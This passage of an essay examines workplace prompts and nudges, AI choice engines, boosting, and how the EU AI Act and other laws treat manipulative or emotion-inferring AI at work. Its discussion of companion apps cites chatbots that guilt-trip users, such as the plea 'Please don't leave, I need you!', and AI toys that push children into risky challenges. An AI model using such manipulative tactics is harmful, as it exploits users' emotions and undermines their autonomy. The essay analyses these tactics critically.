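Most prompts at work aren't mainly for the good of the person who receives them. The table shows who stands to gain from several of the prompts discussed so far and what could justify each one.

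| Prompt | Who mainly benefits | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing warning at work | The employer, colleagues and customers | Preventing harm to others, and the employee's duties |
| Alert about a patient's record | The patient | The clinician's professional duty |
| Suggested reply in a call centre | The employer and perhaps the customer | Fair terms of employment |
| Walking suggestion from an app | The user | The user's consent |
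| Break reminder an adult didn't ask for | The user | The user's own good |

Only the break reminder is clearly paternalistic. Some cases are mixed, since a thief with a stolen payroll login might redirect the employee's own salary. But an employer usually has a better argument for a nudge than the employee's own good. *A Political Justification of Nudging* argues that if planners often can't identify people's true preferences, they could appeal to the costs that biased decisions impose on others. Hausman notes that the "Look right" signs painted on London streets protect tourists and spare Londoners some of the costs of tourists' accidents.

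When an employer justifies a prompt as preventing harm to others, the employee needn't agree that it makes her better off, and she may have no right to opt out. A hospital, for example, can reasonably block an employee from emailing patients' records to a stranger. But the employer still needs evidence that the measure reduces harm enough to justify the burden on staff, and it should be honest about the purpose. If it presents a warning as personal coaching when the warning is there to protect the company, employees can't judge whether the burden is fair.

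Prompts that mainly serve profit need a justification other than preventing harm to others. If a system prompts a call-centre agent to answer faster, for example, it matters whether she shares in the gains or just gets a higher target.

A prompt that isn't paternalistic towards a clinician can still lead the clinician to be paternalistic towards a patient. The Pennsylvania texts encouraged clinicians to ask cancer patients what they wanted, which should give patients more control. A prompt telling clinicians to talk patients out of chemotherapy would steer patients for their own good, even though they would never see the prompt.

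### AI choice engines

Sunstein thinks AI could solve part of the knowledge problem by treating people differently. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a choice engine, which uses information about a person's situation and preferences to recommend what to choose. Someone might ask it for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours. The engine could also correct for present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to the future, by pointing out that a car costing $800 more would save $8,000 in fuel.

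Sunstein distinguishes degrees of paternalism in these tools. An engine that only lists suitable options may not be paternalistic at all. A moderately paternalistic one puts obstacles in the way of bad choices, such as extra clicks or "are you sure you want to?" questions. A highly paternalistic one forbids those choices or makes them extremely difficult.

One argument for tailoring nudges to individuals is that mass nudges can fail. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than those who struggle. Some households would pay not to receive reports on their energy use, and in one large sample the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. A nudge can therefore improve average behaviour while making many people worse off.

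Suppose a break reminder is worth £10 each to 300 of an app's users and annoys the other 700 by the equivalent of £2 each. Sending it to everyone produces a net benefit of £1,600 (£3,000 minus £1,400). If software sorts 80% of each group correctly, it sends the reminder to 240 people who benefit and 140 who don't, for a net benefit of £2,120. If it sorts only 60% of each group correctly, the net benefit falls to £1,240, less than from sending the reminder to everyone. In this example, tailoring helps only if the software sorts more than about 68% of each group correctly.

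Better predictions wouldn't show what counts as a benefit. If Jane sometimes picks cake and sometimes fruit, more data will help software predict her next choice but won't reveal whether the cake or the fruit is the mistake. Rizzo and Whitman point out that people can resolve an inconsistency in more than one way. Asking Jane afterwards may not help if she would have been content with either.

Sunstein warns that choice engines could have biases of their own, and that self-interested companies could use them to exploit customers. He defends them again in *Liberal AI* (2026), arguing that they can improve welfare while respecting autonomy and dignity. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. Liberals such as Mill and Friedrich Hayek defended free choice partly on the grounds that people know their own lives best. That reason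 for leaving decisions to people becomes weaker if software has better information about their lives than they do.

Koralus worries that people who rely on such guidance will gradually stop setting their own priorities, and calls the result "autocomplete for life". Consulting a choice engine about a laptop is much like asking a knowledgeable friend, but the worry is greater when the engine monitors people and interrupts them unasked, because it then also selects which of their choices to flag. Koralus prefers AI that asks questions and helps people reach their own conclusions.

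### Building skill instead of steering

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) describe a similar alternative to nudging called boosting, which means improving people's competence to make their own choices. In one study they describe, small-business owners learned to keep business and household money in separate drawers, and to move money between them only with a written IOU. This training improved their financial practices more than a standard accounting course. In another study, people learned to convert probabilities into simple counts, such as 3 in 100, and were still as good at it 15 weeks later.

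Boosts require people's cooperation, so their purpose has to be clear, and people can decline them. A compulsory security course may teach employees a skill, but they can't decline to take it. Boosts also take time. A nurse who is about to give the wrong dose needs an alert immediately, whether or not it teaches her anything.

Some prompts may both nudge and boost. Sunstein counts warnings and reminders as "educative nudges", and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff agree that these overlap with boosts that help only in a particular situation. To identify a lasting boost, they suggest removing the intervention. It was probably a nudge if people go back to their old behaviour, and more likely a boost if the improvement persists.

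By this test, much phishing training looks like a nudge, even though it is taught as a lesson. In the large Dutch experiment with small firms, the benefit was no longer detectable after two and a half months. The call-centre tool looks more like a boost, since experienced users still worked quickly during outages, but the outages were brief and rare.

An improvement that lasts after the nudges stop doesn't prove that people have gained a skill, because a habit or a fear of being caught can also last. A company that switches off its scam-email warnings for some staff should test them with genuine emails as well as unfamiliar scams. Suppose that before the warnings, staff fell for 10% of the scams and wrongly reported 3% of the genuine emails. If the figures are 6% and 3% after the warnings stop, and a group that never had the warnings hasn't improved, staff have probably become better at telling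 the two apart. If they are 6% and 9%, staff may only have become more suspicious of all emails.

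## Legal limits and proposed safeguards

A prompt can be manipulative or paternalistic and still be legal. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest law on the subject, bans manipulation only when it is likely to cause significant harm. The Act generally doesn't apply to software that only follows rules people wrote by hand, so it wouldn't cover most of the phishing lessons in the field experiments.

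The AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Breaking one can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the examples below come from the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

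### The bans on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system if it uses a certain kind of technique, the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, and the distortion causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A regulator has to establish all three elements and a plausible causal link between them.

To fall under the EU AI Act's ban, a technique must be subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative". The Act doesn't define the last term, but the European Commission takes it to mean techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. People may notice such a technique and still be unable to resist it. The ban doesn't require an intention to manipulate, though philosophers disagree about whether manipulation itself requires one. The ban can therefore cover a chatbot that learned to guilt-trip users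 from its training data. If the manipulation is incidental, the company can avoid the ban by taking suitable precautions.

Material distortion means the technique substantially reduces people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they do something they otherwise wouldn't have done. A large effect in a trial doesn't prove material distortion. The warnings in the 2021 Swiss experiment cut clicks sharply, but they did so by alerting people to a danger. Regulators can act before any distortion happens if the system is capable of causing it. They normally consider the effect on an average member of the group the system targets, but when software tailors its messages to one person, they can consider the effect on that person instead.

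The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe it is, how it accumulates, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. A chatbot that encourages self-harm clearly meets this standard, while one that causes only temporary discomfort normally doesn't.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. It also requires material distortion and significant harm, but a regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. One of the European Commission's examples is an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under this article because anyone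 can be lonely, though exploiting it may still break Article 5(1)(a).

### Inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Unlike the bans on manipulation, it doesn't require proof of harm. In its guidelines, the European Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. The table shows how the guidelines apply to a call centre.

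| What the software does | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Infers from an agent's voice that she is angry | Yes |
| Infers it from the rhythm of her typing | Yes |
| Infers it from the words she types | No |
| Detects that she has raised her voice, without inferring an emotion | No |
| Infers from a customer's voice that he is angry | No |
| Infers an agent's emotions only to train her, with no effect on her job and no results sent to HR | No, on the Commission's reading |

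The medical and safety exception is narrow. An employer can't use it to monitor stress in general or to look for burnout. It could cover monitoring workers who handle dangerous machines or chemicals, but the employer couldn't use that data to assess their performance.

### When monitoring workers is high-risk

A system that the bans don't cover may still be "high-risk", which means it is legal but subject to extra duties. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. The worker category covers freelancers and platform workers as well as employees, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald. Annex III also lists emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban.

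Some lower-risk systems can claim an exemption, but not if they profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or behaviour. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) considers this particularly relevant to monitoring tools that rely on behavioural scores. Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't change a system's classification, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. Both firms interpret the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a consultation draft from May 2026, so the details may change.

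The duties include managing risks, checking for bias, keeping logs and arranging human oversight. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. For the uses listed in Annex III, they now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendments did not postpone the existing bans, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

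### Three systems under the Act

A security product that uses employees' risk scores to decide who gets extra warnings is hardly manipulating them if the warnings are truthful. Fake phishing emails are deceptive, but they fall outside the EU's ban on manipulative AI because the European Commission considers such exercises temporary, beneficial and unlikely to cause significant harm. GoDaddy's phishing test, which falsely promised employees a bonus, would probably have fallen outside the ban too.

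The score is a bigger legal problem than the warning. If the score evaluates how safely each person behaves, the product is probably high-risk. The vendor could argue that the software protects the company's network and doesn't evaluate staff. That argument is plausible for a filter that assesses each email and keeps no record of individuals, but much weaker for a dashboard that ranks employees.

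A tool that prompts call-centre staff to sound warmer is more likely to be illegal. If it infers from an agent's voice that she is impatient, Article 5(1)(f) applies. The employer could argue the tool is only for training, but the training exception appears in the guidelines and not in the article, so a court might reject it. The exception also fits live coaching poorly, because a prompt during a real call changes how the agent does her job that day.

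The vendor could avoid the ban by having the tool report only that the agent is speaking faster than usual, or by having it judge her typed messages instead of her voice. Either version would probably still be high-risk if it evaluated her performance. The ban depends on the type of data, even though an agent may find "your messages seem cold" just as intrusive as a comment on her voice.

The third system is a companion app that answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" This is probably a manipulative technique, but the other two elements, impaired decision-making and significant harm, are harder to establish. In the experiments, most people who kept chatting after such replies repeated that they were leaving, so many could apparently still decide for themselves. The plea kept people chatting for only about 26 extra seconds on average, which is not significant harm.

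In the European Commission's examples, the ban can cover a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with a risk of suicide. It doesn't cover an app that uses human-like features to increase engagement but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Whether the ban covers the goodbye messages depends on how they affect heavy users over months, which no published trial seems to have measured. A regulator would have a stronger case if the users were children. In its guidelines, the Commission warns specifically about AI that simulates emotions in ways that foster unhealthy attachment and manipulate how long children spend with it.

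### What the harm threshold leaves out

If the plea keeps a million users online for an extra 26 seconds a day, together they lose more than 7,000 hours daily. The number of people affected is relevant under the guidelines, but the effect on individuals must also be significant in each case, so a regulator can't just add up small losses. For the same reason, a prompt that shames an employee, or gets a customer to spend £5 she would rather have kept, will usually fall outside the ban.

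The threshold also leaves room for covert paternalism. The European Commission says the ban doesn't cover, for example, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because the benefit to users' health outweighs any stress they may feel. The ban doesn't address Hausman and Welch's objection to well-meant subliminal messages, because steering people without their knowledge doesn't by itself count as significant harm.

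The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the threshold high and partly subjective. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the Act is unlikely to prevent harm that builds up over months of seemingly insignificant conversations with a chatbot. The guidelines do count cumulative harm, so the main obstacle may be proof, because a regulator would have to separate the chatbot's effect from everything else in the user's life.

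*AI Companions* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, identifies 276 "dark patterns", designs that mislead or pressure users, in five popular companion apps. This suggests that such techniques are common, but a count can't show whether they do enough harm to be illegal.

EU consumer law may be more useful against the goodbye messages because it doesn't require significant harm. It bans misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision about a transaction, which can include a decision to keep using a service. But *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report with the European consumer organisation BEUC, finds that consumer law, data protection law and the AI Act all offer limited protection in practice against designs that create dependency. Consumer law also doesn't protect employees from their employer,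 but they can turn to data protection law, which requires fair treatment of personal data whether or not AI is involved.

### Platform work, digital fairness and American state laws

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It forbids platforms to process any data, biometric or not, about workers' emotional or psychological state. Platforms must also tell workers about automated monitoring and, if a worker asks, have a person review important decisions, such as suspending an account.

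The directive also bars platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. A courier could therefore object to constant prompts to hurry without having to prove significant harm. The directive gives ordinary call-centre employees none of these rights.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act is meant to fill gaps in EU consumer law, including those on addictive design and unfair personalisation. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 and planned to present a proposal in late 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so regulators can't yet use it against companion apps. Campaigners want it to include a duty of care for AI used in emotionally sensitive settings.

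American state laws mostly require notice or forbid discrimination. New York employers must tell new staff in writing if they monitor email, phone calls or internet use, but they don't have to say what triggers a prompt. The law exempts software that manages email traffic solely to maintain or protect the computer system and doesn't target particular individuals, so a product that scores each employee would probably not qualify.

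Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell staff when they use AI in employment decisions such as discipline, promotion or selection for training. A risk score that determines who gets extra lessons could therefore require notice. The law also forbids discriminatory uses of AI. California's civil rights rules on automated employment decisions, in force since October 2025, likewise focus on discrimination.

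From 1 January 2027, further California rules under the state's privacy law will require employers to tell workers about certain automated decisions and, in many cases, to let them opt out or appeal. The rules cover software that wholly or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about matters such as pay or dismissal, so they wouldn't cover most prompts.

### Safeguards and their costs

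Telling people what triggered a prompt helps them judge why it appeared. The European Commission encourages companies to be open about how their systems work, and Bovens's standard that a watchful person should be able to spot each nudge supports explaining individual prompts. A one-line explanation takes little effort. Publishing the exact threshold is riskier, because attackers could design emails to stay just below it.

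A general notice that a system uses AI is a weaker safeguard. The Embassy of Good Science's *Policy brief "Ethical challenges of AI companions"* describes how people can become attached to an AI even when they know it is one. Krook adds that labels may even deepen their trust.

Letting workers contest prompts helps when the software is wrong. Microsoft lets users report false positives, and the Platform Work Directive requires human review of more serious decisions. The main drawback is the time reviewers need. If 5,000 employees each get twelve warnings a month and contest 1% of them, reviewers have 600 cases to check each month, which takes 50 hours at five minutes each. Reviewers also need a record of what happened. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, note that audit logs improve accountability but create privacy risks. An employer could reduce those risks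 by deleting the records of uncontested prompts after a few weeks.

Keeping coaching data separate from discipline addresses the fear that can make a nudge feel like a threat. The European Commission makes this a condition of using emotion recognition to train staff, and Dameff and Mirian urged employers to stop punishing people who fail phishing tests. Staff are more likely to trust a promise of separation if managers can't open the records. But an employer may want an exception for records that show someone is stealing customer data, and staff may distrust a promise that has exceptions. Separation could also make prompts less effective, since managers were involved in two of the more successful interventions, the Swiss warning email and the coaching at Penda Health.

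Limiting how often software prompts people reduces alert fatigue, and limiting how it tailors prompts stops it from searching for each person's weaknesses. The Commission calls for limits on time, scale and individual use, though only for emotion recognition that relies on the medical or safety exception. Prégent and Grinbaum list restrictions on AI use among the possible responses to manipulative practices. A cap on prompts will sometimes block a useful one, so the system should send the most serious warnings first.

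Less tailoring can also make a nudge less effective, as in the example of Anna and Ben. A company might keep some of the benefit by letting the software choose only among messages that give a true and relevant reason.

Independent trials would test whether a prompt works, which none of these measures does. Sunstein calls randomised trials indispensable, and EU medical device law provides a partial model. *Reaching the last mile* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) explains that software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs clinical evidence and an outside review. A tool like AI Consult would probably need both, though the evidence wouldn't have to come from a randomised trial. The AI Act doesn't require employers to run such a trial before prompting staff.

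Trials can be slow and expensive, especially when the likely benefit is modest, as with AI Consult. Companies may also design their products to avoid the requirement. Marsfeldt and colleagues found that seemingly minor choices in a chatbot for stroke survivors, such as how proactive it is, can change which legal duties apply. A company could therefore present a medical prompt as general wellbeing advice.

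If a system had an end date, anyone who wanted to keep it would have to show that it works. Legislatures sometimes put "sunset clauses" in laws for this reason, but no law seems to require an end date for workplace prompts. The Platform Work Directive comes closest, because it requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. An employer could go further by setting a minimum benefit in advance and switching off a security prompt after a year unless a trial had shown that benefit.

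Employers could switch off useful prompts because their trials were too small to detect the benefit. A firm with 500 employees has little chance of detecting a two-point fall in clicks, because that takes thousands of participants. Small firms would have to pool their results or rely on an independent trial of the product. The end date could then apply to the product instead of to each firm that uses it.
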